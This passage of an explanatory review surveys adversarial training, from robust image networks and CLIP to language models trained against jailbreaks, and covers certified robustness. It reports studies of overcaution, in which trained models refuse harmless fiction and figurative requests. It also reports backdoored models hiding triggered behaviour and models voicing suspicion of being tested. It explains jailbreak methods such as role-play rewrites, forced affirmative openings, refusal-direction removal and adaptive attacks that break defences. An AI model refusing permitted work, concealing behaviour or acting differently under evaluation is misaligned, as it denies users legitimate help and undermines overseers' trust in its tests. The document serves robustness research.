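The comparison somewhat favours the robust networks, because Salman and colleagues could choose the best attack size for each dataset, which a developer who needs one network for many tasks can't do. They also acknowledge that an earlier study, *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019), found that an ordinary ImageNet network gave better standard accuracy on new tasks than a robust one. Even so, the gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are large enough to rule out the idea that robust training simply makes a representation worse.

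### Reconstructing images

Other evidence suggests that robust training brings representations closer to what people see. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tried to recover a picture from its representation alone. If R(x) is the representation of image x, they started from an unrelated picture x₁ and searched for the change δ that brought it closest to the target picture x₂:

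minimise over δ: ‖ R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂) ‖

Suppose that x₁ is a picture of a dog and x₂ is a picture of a fish. With an ordinary network, the search ends with a picture that still looks like the dog but has almost the same representation as the fish. With a robust network, it ends with a picture that looks like a fish. The robust networks had trained against small total changes, but the search had to alter the picture by far more than that to get close to the target's representation.

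The method also worked on kinds of objects the network had never trained on, and even on artificial patterns. In another test, Engstrom and colleagues searched for pictures that made a single number in the representation as large as possible. The pictures often looked meaningless for ordinary networks but showed recognisable features for robust ones.

An ordinary representation might contain just as much information as a robust one and only be harder to search. Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, instead trained a second network to turn representations back into pictures. This network also produced better reconstructions from robust representations, so the difference is less likely to have come only from the search.

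Neither experiment shows that a robust network represents everything that people notice. Engstrom and colleagues' reconstructions resemble the originals without matching them exactly, and robust networks can be excessively invariant, as when they kept giving redrawn digits the old label. Robust training seems to make the contents of a representation easier for people to recognise, even if it also removes things that people can see.

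### Shape, texture and fine detail

Ordinary networks often recognise objects by texture, such as fur or scales, while people rely more on shape. Researchers test this with Stylized ImageNet, a set of images whose original textures have been replaced, leaving shape as the main clue. Salman and colleagues found that robust networks did better on it than ordinary ones, both with and without further training on such images. This suggests a shift from texture towards shape, but the evidence is indirect because robust networks may also cope better with unusual images in general.

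Despite the shift, robust networks must still represent texture in some form, because they can be used for style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the colours and textures of another. Style transfer fails with an ordinary ResNet but works with a robust one. According to *Discussion and Author Responses*, it works to some extent even with only the robust network's last layer.

The loss of fine detail is clearer. Salman and colleagues explain it with a task in which a single pixel determines the class. If the pixel's brightness differs by δ between the classes, a network that has learned to ignore every change up to a larger limit ε can't tell them apart. Real tasks are less extreme, but distinguishing similar birds or car models also depends on small differences.

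Salman and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Training against a total change of 3 worked best for transfer to CIFAR-10, and 1 worked best for CIFAR-100, but the best value was about ten times smaller for the other ten datasets. CIFAR images are tiny, so enlarging them to ImageNet's size spreads each detail over many pixels. When the researchers shrank the other datasets' images to the same tiny size and enlarged them again, attack size affected transfer much as it had for CIFAR. They don't regard this as conclusive, since image resolution is only a rough measure of how much detail a task requires. It still gives developers a good reason to train against weaker attacks when the classes differ only in small details.

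### Unequal losses between classes

An average can also hide large losses in some classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 creates large differences between classes in standard and robust accuracy, because it sacrifices accuracy on the difficult ones. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found that ordinary networks also have these gaps, even with equal numbers of images per class, and that adversarial training tends to widen them. According to *GF-Score* (2026), their work showed robust accuracy differing by more than 30 points between classes.

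A simple example shows how a training goal that looks fair can have this effect. Two equally common classes lie on a line. Class A is centred on −3 with a standard deviation of 1, and class B is centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 2. An attacker can shift every item by a fixed amount towards the other class. The classifier puts one boundary between the classes, where the total number of mistakes under this attack is lowest.

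| Attack in training | Boundary | Class A misclassified without an attack | Class B misclassified without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.78 | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Shift of 0.5 | −0.57 | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Shift of 1 | −0.34 | 0.4% | 4.7% |

The same shift can cause more errors in the compact class A, because many of its items lie at nearly the same distance from the boundary. Adversarial training therefore moves the boundary away from A and into B, which was already the harder class. Without an attack, the average error rises only from 2.1% to 2.6%, but B's error rises by more than half while A's falls.

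Unequal losses matter most when the weak class is important. Benz and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where an attacker could target the class "human". A developer who wants a system that almost never fails needs to know the robust accuracy of the worst class as well as the average. *GF-Score* lists several proposed remedies, such as giving weak classes more weight in training or adapting the strength of the attack to each class.

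### Large vision-language encoders

Most of these experiments used networks trained to sort photographs into fixed classes. Many newer systems instead build on CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and another for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar representations. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's representation with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat". According to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), most large models that can discuss images use CLIP's image encoder, so a weakness in that encoder can affect all the models that use it.

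Training such a model adversarially from the beginning is very expensive, so researchers usually take the finished encoder and fine-tune it on attacked images. This can break the match between pictures and phrases. A method called FARE avoids much of the problem by using the original encoder, f₀, as the teacher for the new one, f:

loss = E [ max over δ in Δ of ‖ f(x + δ) − f₀(x) ‖² ]

The training needs no labels, because the target for each attacked picture is the unaltered picture's original representation. Since δ can be zero, the loss also penalises any change in the representations of ordinary pictures. *LORE* (2025) describes a related method with an explicit constraint that protects performance on ordinary pictures, and a setting that controls how much of that performance the developer gives up for robustness.

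The loss of fine detail seems to carry over to these encoders. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) added a little random noise to ordinary pictures and measured how much their representations changed. They changed much less in adversarially fine-tuned encoders than in the original CLIP. The training is partly meant to reduce this sensitivity, but the reduction also made the encoders less useful for the paper's own defence, which alters a suspicious picture at the time of use to undo an attack. The defence helped the original CLIP most. Among the fine-tuned encoders, it helped the one trained with FARE more than two trained with labels, which suggests that staying close to the original preserves some of its sensitivity.

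The benefits for interpretability also seem to carry over. *LORE* reports that its image representations are easier to interpret. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) extended robust training to CLIP's text encoder and found that a text could be reconstructed more accurately from its robust representation. Pairing the new text encoder with a robust image encoder didn't reduce performance on images. In both cases, though, the researchers were testing their own methods.

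Salman and colleagues' gains in standard accuracy are less likely to carry over to CLIP. They trained a new last layer for every task, which can adapt to a changed representation, while CLIP has to match pictures to phrases without that adjustment. Recent work on CLIP therefore aims to preserve standard accuracy.

The gain in robustness depends partly on the training data. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP much as it was originally trained, by matching pictures from the web to their captions, but with the pictures attacked. This gave better robustness than earlier fine-tuning methods, but using the same objective on ImageNet pictures brought no improvement. One version of CLIP, fine-tuned on 100,000 captioned pictures, had an average accuracy over 14 datasets of 56.07% without an attack and 33.62% under AutoAttack, even though the attacker could change each pixel by only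 one brightness level, an eighth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

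## What adversarial training changes in language models' behaviour

Developers use adversarial training on language models mainly to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Attack and training alternate as they do for image classifiers, but a failure is now a whole answer that helps with something harmful. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, write the goal as

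minimise over θ: E [ max over x′ in A(x) of E[ h(x, y) ] ]

Here x is a harmful request, y is the model's answer, and h is 1 if the answer helps with the original request and 0 if it doesn't. A(x) replaces the perturbation set and contains every disguised version of x that an attacker can produce, though nobody can list them all. The inner average is needed because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the model can refuse a prompt once and give a harmful answer to the same prompt the next time.

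### Three places to attack

The most realistic training attacks are written prompts. Either another language model rewrites the request, or a program searches for wording that makes a refusal less likely. This is slow because words, unlike pixels, can't change by small steps, so the search has to try many candidates. Akhondzadeh and colleagues evaluated about 228,000 attempts in each round of training for one model with 8 billion parameters.

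Faster methods attack the numbers inside the model. A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, and an attack can shift these numbers along the gradient, just as PGD shifts pixels. CAT trains models on attacks of this kind. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead shifts the activations, the numbers that the model computes in its later layers. The shifted numbers usually match no text that a user could type, so robustness to them may not carry over to written attacks. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) tested CAT on five models. On one of them, Llama2-7B, CAT lowered the success rate of one written attack from 58% to 19.5% but raised that of another from 11% to 31%.

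Whichever attack a developer uses, the training target is normally a refusal. A model can reach that target by refusing everything, so a second term in the loss protects ordinary answers. Coalson and Hong use

loss = −log P(refusal | harmful request) + λ · KL( original model ‖ new model )

The second term penalises any departure from the original model's answers to harmless requests. For a small model, raising λ from 0 to 2 increased the share of harmless requests it answered from 40.8% to 94.5%, while the average success rate of four attacks rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found a larger effect with a similar term. After one round of training, a model trained with the term answered 75.6% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, while one trained without it answered none.

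### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

XSTest, the most common benchmark for over-refusal, has 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer program, and 200 harmful requests for comparison. Such harmless requests are rare in most training data, so a model can easily learn to refuse requests because they resemble harmful ones.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 500 attacks, 450 of them disguised as fiction, and 500 harmless requests, only 5 of them about fiction. The rule "refuse anything fictional" gives the desired response to 945 of these 1,000 prompts. In use, the model might receive 1,000 harmless requests for stories and 9 attacks disguised as stories, and the rule would refuse all 1,009. If the developer adds 450 harmless requests for stories to the training data, the rule gives the desired response to only 945 of 1,450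 prompts, so training would push the model harder towards a better rule.

Including harmless prompts that look harmful among the protected requests doesn't always keep a model answering harmless requests normally. For one of their models, Akhondzadeh and colleagues took half of the 1,000 protected requests from collections of such prompts. The trained model failed to answer 56% of XSTest's harmless requests normally, up from 20% before training.

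Few ordinary requests resemble those in XSTest, so a high refusal rate on it may matter little to the average user. The same may be true of the difficult chemistry questions that Anthropic's filters flagged. But a model that passes a test on ordinary requests can still be almost useless to a crime novelist.

### CHASE and its refusals of fiction

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained two language models against each other to find out whether more varied training attacks make a model robust to unfamiliar ones. The attacker rewrites harmful requests and starts without any examples of known jailbreaks. Its reward for a rewrite is

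reward = (1 − r) · (s + c)/2 · I

The value of r is 1 if the target model refuses and 0 otherwise. The scores s and c, from 0 to 1, measure how specific and how convincing the answer is, and I measures how well it serves the original request. Multiplying by I stops the attacker from being rewarded for turning a dangerous request into an innocent one. The answer may then be perfectly specific and convincing, but I is 0, so the reward is 0. An average of the two factors would still give a reward of 0.5.

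Both models learn by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes several responses, and each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four responses have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all four have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

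The defender, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refused almost every plain harmful request and answered almost every successful rewrite, so the responses in a GRPO group rarely differed. GRPO raised its refusal rate on the rewrites from 0% to only 48%. Markasserithodi and colleagues then sampled many responses from this partly trained model and trained it to imitate the best refusals, along with helpful answers to ordinary instructions.

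The tests covered five kinds of attack that the defender had not trained on, using 100 harmful requests from each of two collections. No attack success rate is reported, but the share of attacks that the model didn't refuse is a rough equivalent. The main measure, the StrongREJECT score, is 0 for a refusal and rises to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. The table averages the results from the two collections.

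| Attack | Not refused, before | Not refused, after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in response to refusals | 90.5% | 87.0% | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Branching search over rewrites | 64.5% | 41.5% | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Evolutionary search | 70.5% | 32.0% | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Persuasion | 82.5% | 55.0% | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Translation into rarer languages | 27.0% | 27.0% | 0.07 | 0.10 |
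| Average | 67.0% | 48.5% | 0.48 | 0.27 |

The average score fell by 43.2% after the first round of training and by 76.0% after three rounds. But after the first round the model failed to refuse almost half of the attacks, and an attacker who adapted to its refusals succeeded nearly as often as before. On a separate standard test, attacks prepared in advance by two automatic methods never succeeded, while hand-written ones succeeded 27.8% of the time.

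The variety of attacks did matter. When Markasserithodi and colleagues trained a defender on prompts from the first method in the table instead of their attacker's rewrites, and changed nothing else, the average score fell by only 28.6%. That defender did well against the method it had trained on and much worse against most of the others.

The trained model refused none of 100 ordinary instructions, from the same source as the helpful answers in its training data. On XSTest, it refused more than half of the harmless requests:

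| Type of harmless request (25 of each) | Refused |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 4% |
| Definitions | 24% |
| Historical events | 32% |
| Words with two meanings | 56% |
| Nonsensical discrimination against a real group | 56% |
| Real discrimination against an invented group | 60% |
| Harmless targets | 72% |
| Figurative language | 76% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 84% |
| Harmless settings, such as games and fiction | 92% |
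| All types | 55.6% |

Markasserithodi and colleagues regard this pattern as a strength, because earlier research found that 98% of jailbreaks collected from the internet involve pretence. But most pretence on a public chat service is probably harmless. The hand-written attacks that still succeeded also used role play, so the model refused most harmless fiction without reliably blocking harmful role play. The researchers acknowledge that the model responds to a request's framing rather than the user's intent.

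The model's general ability also fell, from 7.42 to 5.50 on MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10. Its score fell most on tasks that require reasoning and only a little on coding.

### Rewards for answering harmless requests

CHASE's GRPO stage used only harmful prompts, and harmless ones appeared only in the imitation stage. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a method developed at Microsoft that rewards the defender throughout training for both resisting harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. An attacker and a defender take turns learning by GRPO. On harmful requests, the defender's reward falls as its answer becomes more useful to the attacker, and on harmless requests the reward rises with helpfulness. Training normalises each kind of reward separately so that neither dominates. The attacker trains alone first, because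 otherwise the defender blocks nearly everything from the start, its rewards hardly vary, and it learns little.

The defender, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, became more robust when it trained against a larger attacker:

| | Before | Attacker with 7 billion parameters | Attacker with 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
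| Attack success, collected role-play jailbreaks | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 4.4% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests refused | 0.8% | 4.4% | 11.2% |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge | 73.5% | 73.4% | 73.3% |

Adversarial training left the models' general knowledge almost intact. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe compliance with harmless requests as high, and on XSTest it changed by no more than it varies between training runs. On WildJailbreak, however, refusals of harmless requests rose to 14 times their original rate with the stronger attacker.

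*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-play method in which one model acts as both attacker and defender. Half of the starting requests are harmless, and the attacker tries to make these look suspicious. It earns a reward if the defender refuses them, just as it does if the defender answers a harmful request. The defender therefore keeps training on harmless requests that look suspicious and target its current weaknesses, without anyone having to write them.

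Liu and colleagues also prove that if this contest reaches an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender's answer to every prompt is safe. They assume that a plain refusal always has a reward of zero and an unsafe answer a negative one. If the defender's answer to some prompt had a negative reward, the attacker could keep the defender's average reward below zero by always sending that prompt. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so this wouldn't be an equilibrium. The theorem relies on a perfect judge of safety, and real training may not reach an equilibrium. The theorem also doesn't ensure that the model answers harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything satisfies its conclusion.

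Self-play training barely increased refusals of harmless requests on XSTest, and reduced them on some models. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of harmless requests refused fell from 5.2% to 4.0%, while attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 86.4% to 48.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refusals fell from 7.6% to 5.1% and attack success from 67.5% to 21.4%. Attacks that adapt over several turns of conversation still succeeded against the trained Qwen model 80% of the time, compared with 88% before training.

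Protecting the quality of ordinary answers reduced robustness. Self-play alone cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on a 14-billion-parameter model from 74.2% to 27.2%. But a judge then preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's only 21.0% of the time, down from 36.9%. Adding ordinary conversations to the training raised that preference rate to 38.1% but also raised attack success to 37.2%.

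### Refusing after an answer has begun

A language model writes one token at a time, so a model that nearly always starts with a refusal can still give a harmful answer if an attack makes it start with a word like "Sure". Training on a fixed refusal does little to prevent this, because it doesn't teach the model how to continue from that opening.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues address the problem by using two copies of the same model. The student receives an attacked request and starts to answer. The teacher, a frozen copy, receives the original request and usually refuses. At every position in the student's answer, the teacher calculates which tokens it would write next after the same beginning. Training moves the student's probabilities p towards the teacher's probabilities q by reducing

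KL( p ‖ q ) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum is over the possible next tokens v. Suppose that, halfway through a harmful sentence, the student gives 90% to a word that continues it and 10% to "However", while the teacher gives them 20% and 80%. The loss at this position is about 1.15, and it falls to zero if the student adopts the teacher's probabilities. The student thus learns to turn back from its own harmful answers.

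A theoretical result explains when this should work. Let K be the divergence between everything the student and the teacher might write after a given beginning. Then

| student's chance of refusing − teacher's chance of refusing | ≤ √(K/2)

If K is 0.02 and the teacher turns back 95% of the time, the student turns back at least 85% of the time. Once K reaches 2, the limit on the gap between their rates is 1, so the result guarantees nothing. The actual training only approximates K, so the result gives a reason to use the method but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

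The next table gives the share of 100 harmful requests for which at least one of several attacks succeeded. DAT is an earlier method that trains a model to answer a broad range of generated attacks with a fixed refusal.

| Model and training | At least one attack succeeded | Harmless XSTest requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| with DAT | 44% | 50.0% | 77.3% |
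| with self-distillation | 14% | 31.2% | 78.2% |
| with DAT, then self-distillation | 1% | 35.2% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 100% | 80.0% | 63.8% |
| with DAT | 47% | 42.4% | 63.1% |
| with LAT | 96% | 52.8% | 61.9% |
| with self-distillation | 8% | 44.0% | 63.3% |

Self-distillation greatly improved robustness and hardly affected MMLU scores, but the Qwen model answered fewer than half as many of XSTest's harmless prompts as before. A developer who checked only knowledge tests would have missed the main drawback. Many of the refusals were indirect. For example, when asked how to stop a Python program, the model called the request inappropriate and then explained how to do it. The most successful remaining attack on Llama was to repeat the unmodified harmful request many times, which worked for 5 of the 100 requests.

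### Why the four methods can't be ranked

The tests differ too much to rank the methods from these results, which put AdvGRPO and self-play ahead on harmless requests and self-distillation ahead on robustness. Akhondzadeh and colleagues count a harmful request as a failure if any of a very large number of attempts succeeds, while AdvGRPO's 4.7% on HarmBench is the share of prompts in a fixed collection that succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed 91% of the time.

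The two papers also use different judges. Before adversarial training, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answered 84.0% of XSTest's harmless requests according to Akhondzadeh and colleagues and 95.6% according to Liu and colleagues. This gap of almost 12 points probably comes largely from how strictly each judge treats a partial or grudging answer.

Even the same method can get very different results. Liu and colleagues report that their self-play version of Qwen2.5-7B answers 96.0% of the harmless XSTest requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues report 82.8% for self-play on the same model, a figure they took from a third paper, and present AdvGRPO as better on this measure. LAT's results vary even more. Llama-3-8B with LAT answered 52.8% of the harmless requests in one study and 60% in another. Liu and colleagues found that LAT reduced the share answered by the newer Llama-3.1-8B from 92.4% to 0.4%.

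The comparison between CHASE and self-play holds up despite these problems. Both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the CHASE model answered 44.4% of XSTest's harmless requests and the self-play model answered 94.9%. The use of different judges is unlikely to explain a 50-point gap. Their robustness results can't be compared, so the CHASE model may refuse more but also be more robust. Still, adversarial training clearly doesn't always make a model refuse half of these requests.

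### Recognising the attack instead of the harm

If all the training attacks share some feature, a model can learn to refuse whatever has that feature, as the Redwood team suspected its injury filter had done. The model then refuses harmless requests that have the feature and answers harmful ones that don't.

Automatic attackers make the problem worse when they keep repeating tactics that work. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, where the defender kept learning, no tactic exceeded 30%. A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks soon blocked nearly all of them but did worse on new ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker used a narrower range of tactics as training went on, even though the defender was also learning. They suggest this may be why the defender remained weak against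 collected role-play jailbreaks.

A model can also learn to give one particular refusal without becoming more inclined to refuse in general. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 answers to plain harmful requests from the Qwen model trained with DAT, and 99.66% of them were identical. Training had made the model's stock refusal much more likely but other ordinary refusals far less likely. When the researchers supplied the first eight tokens of a harmful answer, the model never refused directly. It mostly continued with broken text and sometimes with the harmful answer. The self-distilled model still refused in a substantial share of cases, and its training had made every kind of refusal they measured more likely.

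A more worrying case is a model with a harmful behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that adversarial training could teach such a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. The newer experiments didn't plant hidden behaviours, so they can't confirm or refute this finding, but they show that a model can pass ordinary attack tests even though harmful answers can still be elicited from it.

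Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A low attack success rate is weaker evidence of robustness in real use if the model can detect that it is being tested, although a model that suspects a test may behave the same way outside one. The article does not link the suspicion to adversarial training.

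### Several internal routes to refusal

Coalson and Hong trace many successful jailbreaks to a weakness in how models represent refusal. Researchers can estimate a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. If h is the list of activations for a prompt and r is the refusal direction, the following operation removes that direction:

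new h = h − ( h · r / ‖r‖² ) · r

For example, removing the direction r = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), so the model loses only the information in the first number. In four models, removing a single direction sharply increased attack success. Six kinds of jailbreak with very different wording also weakened this direction, by up to 83%.

Their remedy is to train the model to refuse in several independent ways:

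1. Find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing.
2. Remove this direction and all those found earlier from the model's activations on harmful requests.
3. Train the model to refuse without them, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.
4. Repeat, for ten rounds in all.

Coalson and Hong report that their method reduced the average attack success rate from 28.4% to 1.6% across five models and six attacks. LAT reached 2.1% in the same tests, a difference that is not statistically significant. They report a stronger advantage over LAT on harmless requests, with their models answering 88.5% of them, compared with 77.6% for LAT.

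The 88.5% figure is an average across XSTest and ordinary instructions, which nearly every model answers. On XSTest alone, the average share of harmless requests answered fell from 92.4% before training to 79.6% after it. The 79.6% may be too favourable, because the models were trained on 200 of XSTest's harmless requests and tested on the other 50. Individual models answered between 46% and 96% of the harmless requests after training. Average accuracy on six tests of general ability fell only slightly, from 63.4% to 62.9%.

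After training, Llama3-8B still refused 99% of harmful requests when Coalson and Hong removed all ten internal directions at once. In a variant trained with only the latest direction removed in each round, removing all the directions at once raised attack success from 0% to 97%. Jailbreaks weakened the first five directions unevenly, so some always remained active. The last five were almost inactive on every kind of prompt, and Coalson and Hong don't know how the later rounds improved the model. They suggest that it may refuse through mechanisms that a single direction can't capture.

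One attack still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma2-9B, while three of the four rival methods kept its success rate to 6% or less. The six attacks were all existing methods, and none was designed to suppress several directions together. An adaptive attack that did so would be a stronger test of the proposal.

### Refusals in widely used models

All of these experiments used fairly small models whose parameters are public. Developers of the large commercial models publish their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) says in its summary that the model rarely refused harmless requests in the company's standard evaluations. That result reflects all of the model's safety training, so it doesn't show what adversarial training alone contributed.

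The same summary compares models on computer security tasks. Without the additional safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and ambiguous tasks more often than any other model, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

Users also meet refusals that come from filters outside the model. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented two versions of one underlying model. Only Fable, the version open to everyone, has strict safeguards for security and biology. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than its predecessor's, and Anthropic says they are just as robust. The 55% is a relative change in all blocked requests, including harmful ones, so it can't be used to calculate how often harmless requests are refused.

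## How to measure very low failure rates and their price

Attacks give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may still succeed. A mathematical certificate gives a lower limit by proving that no change within a given perturbation set alters the system's answer to a particular input.

If a classifier gets 300 of 1,000 test images wrong under attack, and certificates prove that its correct answers on another 550 are robust, its robust accuracy is between 55% and 70%. The remaining 150 images are unresolved because the attack caused no error on them and no certificate rules one out.

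The gap between the two limits is often wide. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports both figures for a network traffic classifier. The share of inputs that survived attack was higher than the certified share in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of the difference arises because the attack figure leaves out inputs that the classifier got wrong even without an attack. The attacks were also computed on a different model, which tends to weaken them and so raise the upper limit.

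*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports a network trained for certification that reaches 53.69% standard accuracy and 35.84% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, for changes of up to 8 brightness levels. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, which has no certificate, has a standard accuracy 40 points higher, and its measured robust accuracy is 38 points above the first network's certified accuracy. For changes of up to 2 levels, standard accuracy with certified training rises to 79.21% and certified accuracy to 65.08%.

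### Randomized smoothing

Exact proofs are impractical for large networks, because a program has to trace how every allowed change affects every internal signal. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid looking inside the network at all. They add random noise to many copies of an image, have the network classify each copy, and answer with the most common class. The noise is normally distributed, with standard deviation σ for each colour value. If the network gives the same class for a share p of the noisy copies, and p is more than one half, then no change with a total size below R can alter the combined answer:

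R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above the mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.975) is about 1.96, so σ = 0.25 and p = 0.975 give a certified radius R of 0.49.

The proof considers the most fragile network consistent with p, which separates the classes with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. A change of size s towards the boundary lowers the share of correct copies from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), which stays above one half as long as s is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Real networks have curved boundaries, so the certificate can be far too cautious. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier that no attack can fool but whose certified radius can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

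More noise increases σ but makes the picture harder to recognise, which lowers p. If doubling the noise to 0.5 reduces p from 0.975 to 0.69, the radius shrinks from 0.49 to 0.25. The results on CIFAR-10 show the same trade-off. Each cell after the second column gives the share of test images that were classified correctly and certified for that column's total change.

| Noise σ | Standard accuracy | Change of 0.25 | Change of 0.5 | Change of 1.0 | Change of 1.5 |
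|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros come from limited sampling. Nobody can calculate p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used the results to estimate a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, this bound is slightly below 1, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

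An attacker who shifts all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels makes a total change of about 1.74, which is beyond the last column. These certificates therefore give little information about the attack that most CIFAR-10 research uses.

Certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. At 110 seconds each, ImageNet's 50,000 test images take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor (*RRISE*, 2026). The network also has to train on noisy images, which adds to the training cost and lowers standard accuracy, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026). According to *LipNeXt* (2026), which pursues certificates that don't rely on sampling, even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for critical security uses. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) eases the tradeoff in choosing the noise level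 σ by setting it separately for each image. The guarantee still holds if the chosen level stays the same throughout the certified region.

### Attacks designed for the defence

No existing method gives a useful formal guarantee for a language model against an attacker who can write anything, so developers have to test their defences with attacks. Many have used fixed lists of old attacks, or automatic attacks that aren't adapted to the defence.

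Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider hides in material an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

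The attacks all followed the same general loop of trying prompts, observing how the system responded, and revising the ones that worked best. Programs did this by several methods, and more than 500 people did it in an online competition. On a selected group of tasks and defences, an automatic search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A developer who uses only automatic attacks may therefore overestimate a system's robustness.

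Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers a lot of computing power, so they established that the defences could be broken but not how much effort a break requires. They also used different tests for different defences, so the results can't be used to rank them. They conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust and can only show that a serious attempt failed to break it.

When a system can reject inputs, an attack that ignores the rejection step can produce inputs that the system rejects, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. *FADER* (2020) therefore uses an attack that searches for inputs the system both accepts and gets wrong.

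### How many trials a rare failure needs

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. A developer who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To claim at most one failure in a million with the same confidence, the developer needs about three million trials with no failures.

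Labelling three million trials would cost about $1 million at the price in Redwood Research's first report, about $10,000 for 30,000 examples. An automatic judge is cheaper, but its mistakes matter more when failures are rare. If the judge misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n trials with no detected failures doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will produce about 300 false reports in three million trials, which someone has to check.

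Comparing two systems takes more failures than most tests produce. If one system fails twice as often as another, a test must produce about 24 failures from the better system and 47 from the worse one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the better system fails once in 100,000 trials, that takes about 2.4 million trials of each system. Redwood Research's tests found only two or three misses per filter, far too few for such a comparison.

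Rare failures become likely when a system is in heavy use. A failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per attempt has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 100,000 attempts:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

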